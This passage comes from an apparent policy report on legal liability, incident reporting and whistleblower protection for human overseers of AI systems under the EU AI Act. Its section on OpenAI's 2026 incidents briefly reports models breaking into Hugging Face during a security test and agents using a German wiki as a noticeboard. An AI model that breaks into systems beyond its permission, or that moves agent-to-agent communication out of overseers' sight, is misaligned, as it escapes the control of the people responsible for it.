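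Tennessee's nursing board at first decided to take no action against Vaught. In 2019, police arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The board then reversed its decision, and in July 2021 revoked her licence and fined her $3,000. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient safety organisation, accused the board of outcome bias and of failing to distinguish human error from at-risk and reckless behaviour.

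At the trial in March 2022, the prosecution presented the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught said that nurses used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to because a computer upgrade was causing delays. She said Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. Other witnesses agreed that overrides were common. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but his agency had pursued criminal charges only against Vaught.

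The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of gross neglect and the lesser charge of negligent homicide. In May, the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The override would probably pass the substitution test on the trial evidence, since her colleagues did the same. Her failure to read the front of the vial is harder to excuse. The jury convicted her even though it rejected the charge of recklessness, and the nursing board had already revoked her licence. An AI overseer who is also a clinician could likewise be judged separately by an employer, a licensing board and a jury.

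Professional bodies warned that the verdict would discourage staff from reporting errors. An official at the American Hospital Association predicted a "chilling effect", and the American Nurses Association said the case set a dangerous precedent. More than 200,000 people signed a petition for clemency. The reaction shows that many people saw the verdict as a threat, and fear is a common reason for staying silent. But these predictions came before anyone could measure whether nurses were reporting less. A proper test would compare reporting before and after the verdict, in Tennessee and elsewhere, and allow for the pandemic and the shortage of nurses. The case does establish that an admission to colleagues can end up in a criminal investigator's file.

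### Swiss air traffic controllers in court

In Switzerland, two near misses in the air and on the runway ended in opposite verdicts, although neither injured anyone.

The first happened on 15 March 2011, when two aircraft began to take off on crossing runways at Zurich airport. One pilot saw the danger and stopped. Fabian Hummel, the controller, describes the incident in EUROCONTROL's magazine with a colleague, Marc Baumgartner. Journalists were asking the chief executive for interviews before anyone had filed the internal incident report. Two weeks later, Hummel had to stop working in the tower.

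Safety investigators published their findings in 2012, and a prosecutor used them to charge Hummel in 2014. The district court acquitted him in 2016 and recommended changes to the system at the airport and at Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control. The prosecutor appealed, and a higher court found Hummel negligent in December 2018. The Federal Court overturned that verdict in October 2019, mainly over the assessment of the danger. Hummel worked his first training shift back in the tower in April 2021, ten years after the incident.

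By then, the airport and Skyguide had made 21 changes. They had moved most calibration flights to the night, planned for an extra controller at busy times and upgraded the system that warns of runway conflicts. These changes suggest that the working conditions had contributed to the error, but Hummel still faced eight years of legal proceedings.

The second near miss happened on 12 April 2013. According to the Swiss law firm VISCHER, a mix-up between two Ryanair aircraft brought one of them too close to an Airbus operated by the Portuguese airline TAP. Skyguide said in a statement carried by ATC Network's *Federal Court rejects appeal by air traffic controller* that the safety systems on the ground and in the air had worked as planned. The controller still received a fine and a two-year probationary period. The Federal Court confirmed his conviction in June 2019, making him the first controller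 in Switzerland with a legally binding conviction.

The degree of danger seems to have been decisive in both cases. In *TPF 2019 8* (2019), the Swiss Federal Criminal Court found that the 2013 incident had put lives in concrete danger. How close two aircraft come after a mistake depends partly on luck, so this standard differs greatly from one that looks only at the controller's conduct. Controllers also could not easily predict how the courts would rule. Skyguide reports that another controller was acquitted over a near miss in August 2012 only after a higher court reversed the district court's ruling.

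The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, objected in *The Swiss Justice System is setting new unheard-of standards* that the courts had convicted an individual for a shortcoming in the system. Together with other aviation bodies, it asked Switzerland to adopt the European Union's rules. Those rules might not have helped Hummel, because their protection covers only what the authorities learn from a report, and the press knew about the incident before he could have reported it.

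Courts can also hold managers responsible. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that a court near Zurich gave three Skyguide managers suspended sentences for negligent manslaughter over the Überlingen collision because they had left one controller alone on duty. A manager who gives an AI overseer 20 seconds for a check that takes two minutes has made a similar decision, though a court would need evidence of it.

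Safety investigations can supply that evidence, so they may help an overseer as well as harm her. The closest example for AI is the Uber crash in Tempe, where the test driver was the person most exposed to blame. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, Macrae later used the public investigations and press reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. A lawyer could use findings like these to argue that an overseer was in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controlled. But most AI incidents are not investigated this way, so an overseer accused over a loan or a benefits decision would probably have to rely on her employer's files.

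### How jurors judge someone who disagreed with an AI

An overseer's log usually shows both what the AI recommended and what she decided. An experiment on radiologists suggests that this record could count against her if she overrides the AI and is wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in their details about AI. The results for four versions of the brain case are below.

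| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic that gets everything right, and says telling them about AI's errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who disagree with it.

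Agreeing with the AI did not fully protect the doctor, since half of the participants still sided with the patient when both doctor and AI had missed the bleeding. But it was much safer than disagreeing and being wrong. An overseer who knew these figures would have a reason to defer to the AI whenever she was unsure, which would defeat the purpose of having her there. Grayson Baird, a co-author, makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says fear of disagreeing with AI leads to extra scans and tests, which cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

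The order of work also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Both readings were wrong in the second version, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge someone who was right at first and then deferred to the AI.

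In Germany, judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore included 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy, and rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

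The most useful comparison for overseers is between a doctor who chose the standard dose on the AI's advice and one who chose it after rejecting the AI's advice to use a non-standard dose. Americans gave the first doctor an average rating of 5.45 and the second 5.03. German adults gave them 5.24 and 4.94, and German physicians gave them 6.03 and 5.79, though the difference among physicians was small enough to be due to chance. Disagreeing with the AI therefore seems to affect how the public judges a doctor, even one who follows normal practice, and perhaps affects experts' judgments less.

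Participants in all of these experiments read a short written case and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice claims also settle out of court. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to an overseer's chances, but the effect of a correct AI result is too large for an employer to ignore.

An employer can keep a dated record of how often each version of the AI system is wrong on the kinds of cases its overseers handle, so that a court can see that overriding it was sometimes right. Where time allows, it can also have overseers record their own view before they see the AI's output. A caseworker with 45 seconds for each file cannot do this. If her employer required it without changing her target, a prosecutor could cite another rule she had broken.

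### The case for keeping safety files open

Some people would say that an employer should not protect its safety files from courts at all. An injured person often cannot prove what happened without those files. The Dutch prosecutors argue that victims and bereaved relatives have a strong interest in the fullest possible investigation, and that if a suspect did little or nothing wrong, somebody has to explain this to them. They also point out that an investigation can clear a suspect.

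The Vaught case supports this view. The hospital left the error out of its account to the medical examiner and settled with the family on terms that kept the details private. A rule that sealed internal reports would have made this concealment easier. Sealing reports could also hurt an AI overseer. If she had reported three times that her work target left no time to read the records, those reports would be her best defence and the family's best evidence against her employer.

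The argument against letting courts read error reports is that people will write less in them. Overseers might leave out their doubts, and the employer's lawyers might tell the safety team to stop recording causes. The fault would then stay in the system and harm other people, who have as much claim to protection as the first victim.

A fair compromise would let victims and courts see the facts, including the AI's output, the log, the target and earlier warnings, but would bar anyone from using an overseer's own report to punish her for an honest error. The European regulation already does something like this in disciplinary and administrative proceedings. Only a legislature could extend it to criminal and civil trials for AI overseers. Until then, employers should assume a court can read everything in the file.

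### What an employer can do

Employers should first tell staff where the protection stops. A reporting policy could say: "We will not discipline you for an honest error that you report in time, but we cannot stop the police, a court or your licensing body from investigating it. A court may also order us to hand over your report." Stating these limits may deter some people from reporting, but an overseer who learned about them only when the police called would warn all her colleagues not to report.

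The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration*, a non-binding set of principles for aviation organisations, says that it does not override national courts. It recommends that internal rules explain how the organisation stores, protects and discloses safety data. Employers of AI overseers should therefore keep safety reports out of personnel files, where a manager could come across them when preparing an appraisal or answering a request for someone's employment record. A court could still order the employer to disclose the reports. The employer should also set a schedule in advance for deleting names, and suspend it when it expects a claim, because deleting evidence at that point could be illegal and would make the overseer look guilty.

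The overseer may need her own lawyer, because her employer's lawyer works for the employer, whose defence may be that she was careless. Legal costs can be high. Swissinfo reports that a military appeal court ordered a controller convicted over a fatal fighter jet crash to pay half the costs of the proceedings, amounting to 38,000 Swiss francs. An employer could pay for independent advice from the day of a serious event, directly or through insurance, and promise to keep paying if the case goes to appeal.

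Legal advice can conflict with fast reporting. If an AI decision has seriously harmed someone, a lawyer may tell the overseer to write nothing, while the safety team needs to know at once which other cases are at risk. The employer can immediately ask her for the case reference and any information needed to stop further harm, then give her time to get legal advice before she writes a full account. The time she spends waiting for a lawyer should not count towards her reporting deadline.

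Support after an event should not depend on whether the person was at fault. EUROCONTROL's Just Culture Manifesto calls support for the people involved the first priority after an accident. Hummel writes that his heart sank whenever an official-looking letter arrived, and that he feared every unknown caller was a journalist. A year and a half after the incident, his colleagues told him at a union meeting that they wanted him back. He credits them, and says he would not have fought to renew his licence if they had doubted him. Staff later elected him as one of the colleagues who support others after stressful incidents.

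Skyguide now has a procedure for serious incidents that takes the controller off duty until the first internal findings are in. An employer could do the same for AI overseers, but should keep them on full pay and set a date for reviewing the decision, so that a break does not become ten years away from the job. Support must also be available long after the incident, because an overseer may learn only after a year that a decision she has forgotten caused a family to lose its home.

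The safety team also needs some protection. An analyst who closes a report as trivial may look negligent if the same fault later hurts someone. Under the European regulation, states should not prosecute officials over decisions they made when assessing reports if those decisions were reasonable at the time, subject to national criminal law. This protection does not extend to company analysts, so an employer should cover their legal costs on the same terms as the overseers'.

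Finally, the employer should appoint one person in advance, preferably a lawyer, to deal with the authorities. That person should receive every request for safety files, check what the law requires and tell the overseer about the request unless the law forbids it. When the employer hands over a log entry, it should also provide the target, a copy of what the screen showed and any earlier reports of the same fault, because an entry that shows only a quick approval makes the overseer look careless. Managers should not send safety reports to the police on their own initiative. The policy should specify who may do so and for what conduct. The threshold in Article 16(10) would be a reasonable test.

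A single employer is unlikely to get a prosecutor to sign an agreement, but a group of hospitals or councils could ask for a meeting. The group could offer to name experienced overseers who can explain the work, and ask the prosecutor to consult one before deciding whether to bring charges.

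## Turning an internal report into a serious-incident notification

An overseer's report normally stays with her employer. If the report points to serious harm from a high-risk AI system, the AI Act requires the deployer to alert the provider and the authorities. The provider must file a formal notification and investigate. These rules place no duty on the overseer herself, but both organisations may first learn of the harm from her report.

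### The harms in Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption
- somebody breaches a duty under EU law that is meant to protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

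The Act does not specify how much harm counts as serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is meant to clarify this. The Commission released it on 26 September 2025, almost two months after its legal deadline, and took comments until 7 November, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Some passages of the draft are unfinished and contain only empty brackets. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version, so employers should check before relying on the details.

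The draft sets a fairly low threshold for harm to health, which includes an illness that puts someone in hospital or a temporary impairment of a body function. The threshold for fundamental rights is much higher. The draft covers only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. A single family that wrongly loses a month of benefits would probably not qualify. Lost payments also don't fit easily under harm to property, since most of the draft's tests concern damaged objects, though one covers the effect of the loss on people's livelihoods.

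A court could reject the Commission's reading of the rights category and decide that a single breach is enough, because Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" for the other three categories but not for this one. The Commission replies that the duty covers only serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports they did not need to act on. That aim is sensible, but an employer in a doubtful case would be safer to notify.

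### When an overseer approved the output

An overseer's decision usually comes between the AI's output and the harm. The definition of a serious incident still covers these cases because it includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly". Under the draft, an AI error counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. In the European Commission's example, a system's misreading of a medical image is an indirect cause of harm when it leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient.

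However, the draft also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could therefore blame the overseer to avoid filing a report. The moral crumple zone would then become a legal argument for not telling the authority about the machine's mistake.

The argument should fail where the overseer accepted a wrong output. The exclusion covers only unexpected errors, and the Act warns of automation bias. In the simulations Ratwani described, three-quarters of physicians missed an error in text written by AI, so a provider can hardly call it unexpected when a caseworker with 45 seconds per file misses one too. The draft also accepts harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include foreseeable human behaviour. This might even cover a reviewer who approves whole batches unread, if the provider could have predicted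 that some reviewers would do so.

If a doctor wrongly dismisses a correct AI warning and the patient dies, the death would not normally be a serious incident under the Act, because the AI did not malfunction. It might be one if the warning was hard to see or understand. The hospital would still need to know about the override, and other laws might require it to report the death.

The final guidance should state that an overseer who follows a wrong output has not made an unexpected error. Until it does, a deployer can tell the provider about the overseer's target, her training and what her screen showed. These facts make it harder to blame the case on one person's carelessness.

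### Which rules already apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, gives the following dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 73, the provider's duty to report | 2 August 2026 |
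| Articles 6, 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, the reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

Article 73's starting date has not changed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives it as 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out what makes a system high-risk, does not apply yet. The most likely reading is that Article 73 is in force but has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

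A regulator could argue the opposite, because the legislature chose not to postpone Article 73 and Annex III already describes the systems in question. Even on that view, the duty to report a serious incident would not yet bind deployers, because it is in Article 26, which does not yet apply. A benefits office that discovered a serious incident today should still tell the provider, but the Act would not require it to.

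Employers can use the extra time to prepare. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the postponement left the underlying obligations unchanged. Employers with older systems should also check Article 111, which has separate transitional rules for systems already on the market.

### From the overseer's note to the final report

This invented example is set in early 2028, when the rules for benefits systems will apply. In January, an update causes the eligibility checker to merge the records of people with the same name.

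| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 February | The caseworker approves a decision to stop a family's payments, notices a stranger's income an hour later, cancels the decision and reports her mistake. No letter goes out. |
| Thursday 10 February | An analyst on the safety team searches for similar merges and finds 41 households whose payments have stopped. One man could not afford heating, and a hospital admitted him with hypothermia on 3 February. The office restores the payments and stops using the system. |
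| Friday 11 February | The office informs the provider, and then the market surveillance authority. |
| Friday 18 February | The provider files a first report. It gives the software version, the man's injury and the number of households, but not yet the cause of the merges. |
| Friday 25 February | The provider's 15 days run out. The authority, which has seven days from receiving the report, must also have taken appropriate measures by now. |
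| Wednesday 1 March | The provider tells the authority how it plans to repair the name matching, and then installs the repair. |
| Friday 31 March | The provider files the complete report. |

The caseworker's own mistake was a near miss and never became a serious incident, but her note led the analyst to the man in hospital. Without it, the office might have learned of his case only through a complaint, or not at all.

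The office acts under Article 26(5), which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The same paragraph also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. This duty applies whether or not harm has happened, so the office might have had to act on the 41 merged records even if nobody had gone to hospital.

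The provider's time limit under Article 73 depends on the harm.

- The general limit is 15 days.
- If somebody dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the AI was a cause, and within 10 days at the latest.
- The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The draft guidance adds that a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident.

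In each case the provider has to report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the harm, rather than wait for the time limit.

The wording is ambiguous about when the time limit starts. Under Article 73(2), it starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the draft guidance mentions only the provider. The deadline in the example is therefore either 25 or 26 February, and the provider would be wise to assume the earlier date.

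The Act also does not define when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. A safety team's knowledge probably counts as the employer's, and an overseer's might too. If the caseworker had known on Monday that a man was in hospital, the notification period might have started then. The ten days allowed for reporting an ordinary error would be far too long if someone has been seriously harmed, so she should alert the safety team the same day and give her full account later.

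Article 73(5) lets the provider submit an incomplete first report, so nobody has to explain the cause within days. The provider should state in that report that the cause is unknown and leave out any provisional finding of "human error", which would be hard to withdraw later.

Article 73 does not set a date for the complete report, so an investigation could drag on while the caseworker waits to learn whether the provider blames her. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, by contrast, requires a final report within a month of the main notification. A deployer could write a similar deadline into its contract with the provider, along with the right to comment on any claims in the report about the deployer's staff.

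### The provider investigates itself

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, and under the draft it should answer within 24 hours. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files.

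The Act's rule on alterations also protects the caseworker. If the provider installed a repair overnight, nobody could reproduce the screen that hid the source of the income on a second tab. The rule binds the provider, but the deployer's records are just as easy to lose, so the deployer should save a copy of the screen, the logs and the software version on the day it finds the problem.

If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's obligations apply to the deployer as far as they can. Under the draft, this happens once the provider has failed to answer for 24 hours. A small council could then be responsible for investigating software whose code it has never seen, so it should get an emergency contact from the provider before it starts using the system.

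### Reports that never reach an authority

Most of what overseers report falls below the threshold, because nobody was harmed or the harm was too small. Some invented examples illustrate where the threshold probably is.

| Report | Serious incident? |
|---|---|
| A recruiter notices that the AI has rejected a qualified candidate, and invites her to an interview | No, because she lost nothing |
| A caseworker approves a wrong decision and cancels it before the letter goes out | No, because the family lost nothing |
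| A loan officer follows a wrong score and refuses one applicant | Probably not, because the draft looks for harm to rights on a large scale |
| Loan officers follow scores that mark down everyone with names from one region | Probably yes, because the draft gives almost this example |
| An overseer complains that her target leaves 20 seconds for each case | No, because it describes a hazard |

It can be unclear whether an incident is serious enough to report. The draft lists a loan refused because of a wrong score as an example of indirect causation, but under its rule on fundamental rights, a single refusal would rarely be serious enough. An employer can find out that 300 seemingly isolated refusals form a pattern only by collecting individual reports.

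Some systems are outside the duty because they are not high-risk. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, so the bank analyst who releases a payment that the system rightly blocked would not trigger Article 73. The insurance reviewer's case is probably outside the duty too, since the annex covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims.

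Providers of some high-risk systems report incidents mainly under other laws. For AI in medical devices, Article 73(10) limits notifications to breaches of fundamental rights. If a radiology tool leads a doctor to miss a tumour, the hospital and manufacturer would have to check the medical device rules instead. Article 73(9) sets a similar limit for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties. One mistake can also fall under several laws. If the caseworker's letter had revealed the stranger's income to the family, the office might have had to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach.

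The safety team therefore needs a one-page list that shows, for each AI system, whether it is high-risk, which law governs its incidents, who must be told and how quickly. An overseer should be able to report what happened without working this out first. The team then decides whether the incident requires a notification.

Near misses can still reach the provider. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and deployers may supply it. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, in place of the binding template it originally had to adopt. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear nowhere in the Act but three times in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of such models can sign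 to show that they comply. Signatories are expected to consider near misses when they identify and reassess risks. A benefits office could put a similar expectation in its contract with the provider, agreeing to send de-identified near misses each month and requiring the provider to answer them.

### When the report goes to the AI Office

Providers normally report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises two kinds of system: those developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose AI model they are built on, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems of either kind report serious incidents to the AI Office instead, within the same time limits.

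The report on the man in hospital would go to the AI Office if a large AI developer had built the eligibility checker on its own model, and to the national authority if a small software firm had built it on a model licensed from that developer. The exception for a company's own models does not cover AI in regulated products (such as medical devices), critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

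The benefits office would still deal with its national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same group. The AI Office has to forward the provider's report to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the man went to hospital. So the authority in his country might first learn of the incident from the benefits office's own notification.

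The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and keep evidence, and impose fines. These powers could help an overseer whose employer cannot get answers from a large provider. But they exist to enforce the Act, and the AI Office has no separate team that investigates incidents only to learn from them.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

No notification under Article 73 has yet shown how the threshold applies to an overseer's report. The best available evidence comes from Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI only in the EU and China. OpenAI handled three incidents in 2026 in different ways.

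After its models broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test in July, OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes the testing of models before they reach the market, so a break-in by an unreleased model might fall outside the Act. An intrusion also might not count as a serious incident if it caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), for example because the operator stopped it before it damaged anything.

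The Code of Practice goes further than the Act on both points. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories' obligations apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. The law firm also lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 3(49) does not mention.

In a second, less dramatic incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* notes that the DseWiki incident was separate from the Hugging Face one.

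OpenAI may not have had to file the notification. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compares the wiki episode with Article 3(49) and places it below the threshold. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and a neglected website filling with messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property. The filing suggests that companies will sometimes report events that the law may not cover. But OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny by then, so the filing is weak evidence of what a company would do if nobody was watching.

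In the third case, OpenAI did not file a formal report. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office knew of an incident called RubyGems and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If even a company with OpenAI's legal resources can face that uncertainty, a benefits office will need a simple rule for doubtful cases. For example, it could tell the provider about every event that might qualify and record the reasons if nobody notifies the authority.

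The AI Office does not have to wait for reports. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about incidents in their cybersecurity tests. But a regulator can only ask about events it has heard of, and it is much less likely to hear of a wrong benefits decision than of a break-in at a well-known company.

### Whether a notification admits fault

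Article 73 has no clause that protects the reporting company or the person whose mistake a report describes. The aviation regulation, by contrast, makes prevention the sole purpose of reporting and limits how employers and the state may use a report against staff. The European Commission's draft lists "clear accountability" for providers, and to some extent users, among the aims of Article 73, but does not address whether a report counts as an admission of fault.

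Developers of general-purpose models get more reassurance. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the firm act legal finds the same principle in the Commission's reporting template for these models. The firm compares this to notifying a personal data breach, which does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold.

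Even if filing a report does not by itself concede a breach, the company gets only modest protection, because an authority can still use the facts in the report to find one. Employees get no protection. A company could truthfully write that it admits no wrongdoing and that a reviewer approved the output, leaving readers to conclude that the reviewer was at fault.

The Act's confidentiality rules do not close this gap. Article 78 requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, particularly to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security. It does not mention the people whose mistakes appear in a report, and it does not override any duty under national criminal law to provide information. An authority that receives the caseworker's account might therefore have to give it to a prosecutor.

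Article 73 does not require the provider to name the overseer, and data protection law should at least discourage unnecessary names. The deployer can refer to her by a code, keep her original report in its own files, and send the provider only the facts it needs to trace the fault. It can also add to each notification, "This describes what happened and does not find any employee at fault." That would make it harder for the provider to present the deployer's notice as evidence against her, though it would not bind a court.

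Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, while a just culture judges conduct regardless of the outcome. The two conflict only if an employer treats a notification as a sign of guilt. A man's hospital admission is a good reason to tell the authority about a fault, but it doesn't show how careful the caseworker was. The panel that judges her should classify her conduct before it learns whether anyone notified the authority.

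### Independent investigators and leniency for companies

Lawmakers could borrow two ideas from aviation for the AI Act: separating incident reporting from liability, and creating independent investigators. These changes would solve different problems, and the case for independent investigators is stronger.

Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own product. It knows the system best, but it also has the most to gain from blaming an unexpected user error. The market surveillance authority can examine the provider's documents and data, and in some cases its source code. But the authority also enforces the Act, so a provider that speaks openly to it gives evidence to the body that may punish it. An investigator with no power to fine anyone could ask the provider, the deployer and the overseer for their accounts, and might find, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash, that the company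 shared the fault.

The main objection to an investigator for AI incidents is cost. Aviation investigators deal with a few conspicuous accidents, while AI systems may cause many modest harms across dozens of industries. The investigator would have to choose a few cases a year and could not help most overseers. It could still publish findings that other employers and courts might use, such as how many records a person can properly check in an hour.

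Separating reporting from liability is harder to justify for companies. The argument for it is that the reporting threshold is vague, so a company that fears a fine or a lawsuit will decide that an event falls below it. Protection would make the company more willing to report doubtful cases, and authorities would learn of faults sooner.

But a company that stays silent already takes a risk. Swissinfo reports fines of up to 15 million euros for serious breaches of the high-risk rules. A mandatory system can also carry a heavier penalty for failing to report than for the incident itself, which encourages companies to report without excusing what they did. Full protection would be unfair to the man who went to hospital, since he may need the provider's report to prove his claim. It would also reward a provider that filed a report but failed to test its update.

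A narrower separation would avoid most of these problems. Lawmakers could provide that a notification is not an admission, bar anyone from using it to punish a person for an honest error, and let authorities reduce a company's fine if it reported early and fully. The company would remain liable for the harm. No country appears to have tested this combination for AI, so the argument for it relies on experience in aviation, where the law gives much of its protection to the people who report.

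## What whistleblower law adds and what it leaves uncovered

The AI Act protects people who report that somebody has broken it. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to such reports. The Act does not protect an overseer whose mistake appears in an incident notification.

The Directive has a different purpose from just culture. Its preamble describes whistleblowers as a source of information for enforcement, leading to investigations and prosecutions. Typically, an employee notices that their company is breaking the law, and the company has a reason to silence them. Just culture protects people who report an error, often their own, so that the employer can find its cause.

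The legislators were aware of the difference. The preamble notes that EU aviation and maritime rules already protect workers who report "their own honest mistakes", and calls this just culture. The Directive adds whistleblower protection to those rules but does not extend just culture to other sectors. It therefore gives the benefits caseworker no protection like that which a pilot has under Regulation 376/2014.

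### When the protection began

According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission held that people who reported breaches of the Act before then had no automatic protection, although some could rely on product safety, consumer protection or privacy law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI company staff who raise concerns, disagreed. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Whistleblower Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. The dispute still matters to anyone who lost their job after reporting a breach in the spring of 2026.

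The rules for most high-risk systems start later, in December 2027. An overseer who says in a late 2026 report that her employer gives reviewers too little support is reporting a breach of a rule that does not yet apply. She may still have protection on two grounds. The Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", and it covers people who reasonably but wrongly believe that their information falls within its scope. The argument that a breach is very likely would be strong in November 2027 if her employer had no plan to change anything, but it is much weaker a year earlier.

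A directive works mainly through the laws that member states pass to implement it, and these laws may also fall short. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive on artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that every member state had passed such a law by July 2025. But the European Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in their scope and their protection against retaliation. The states had also not yet added the AI Act to them.

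### Who can report what

The Directive covers a much wider group than aviation's list of professions. It protects employees, civil servants, freelancers, trainees, volunteers, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and subcontractors. A content moderator on a temporary agency contract therefore has the same protection as a permanent employee. The Directive also protects colleagues who help someone report and relatives who could face retaliation at work.

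A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules in question, or that defeats their object or purpose. To be protected, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and fell within the Directive's scope, but she does not have to prove the breach. Her motives are irrelevant, so a caseworker who dislikes her manager can still qualify. Someone who knowingly reports false information loses protection and can face a penalty.

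Public bodies and private employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, though member states may exempt small public bodies. The employer has to acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and tell the reporter within a further three months what it has done or plans to do. The reporter can also go straight to the national authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that would work and carry no risk of retaliation, but the Directive does not require people to do so.

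The conditions for going to the press are stricter. The reporter must already have told the authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, or must have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- Telling the authority would expose her to retaliation.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence.

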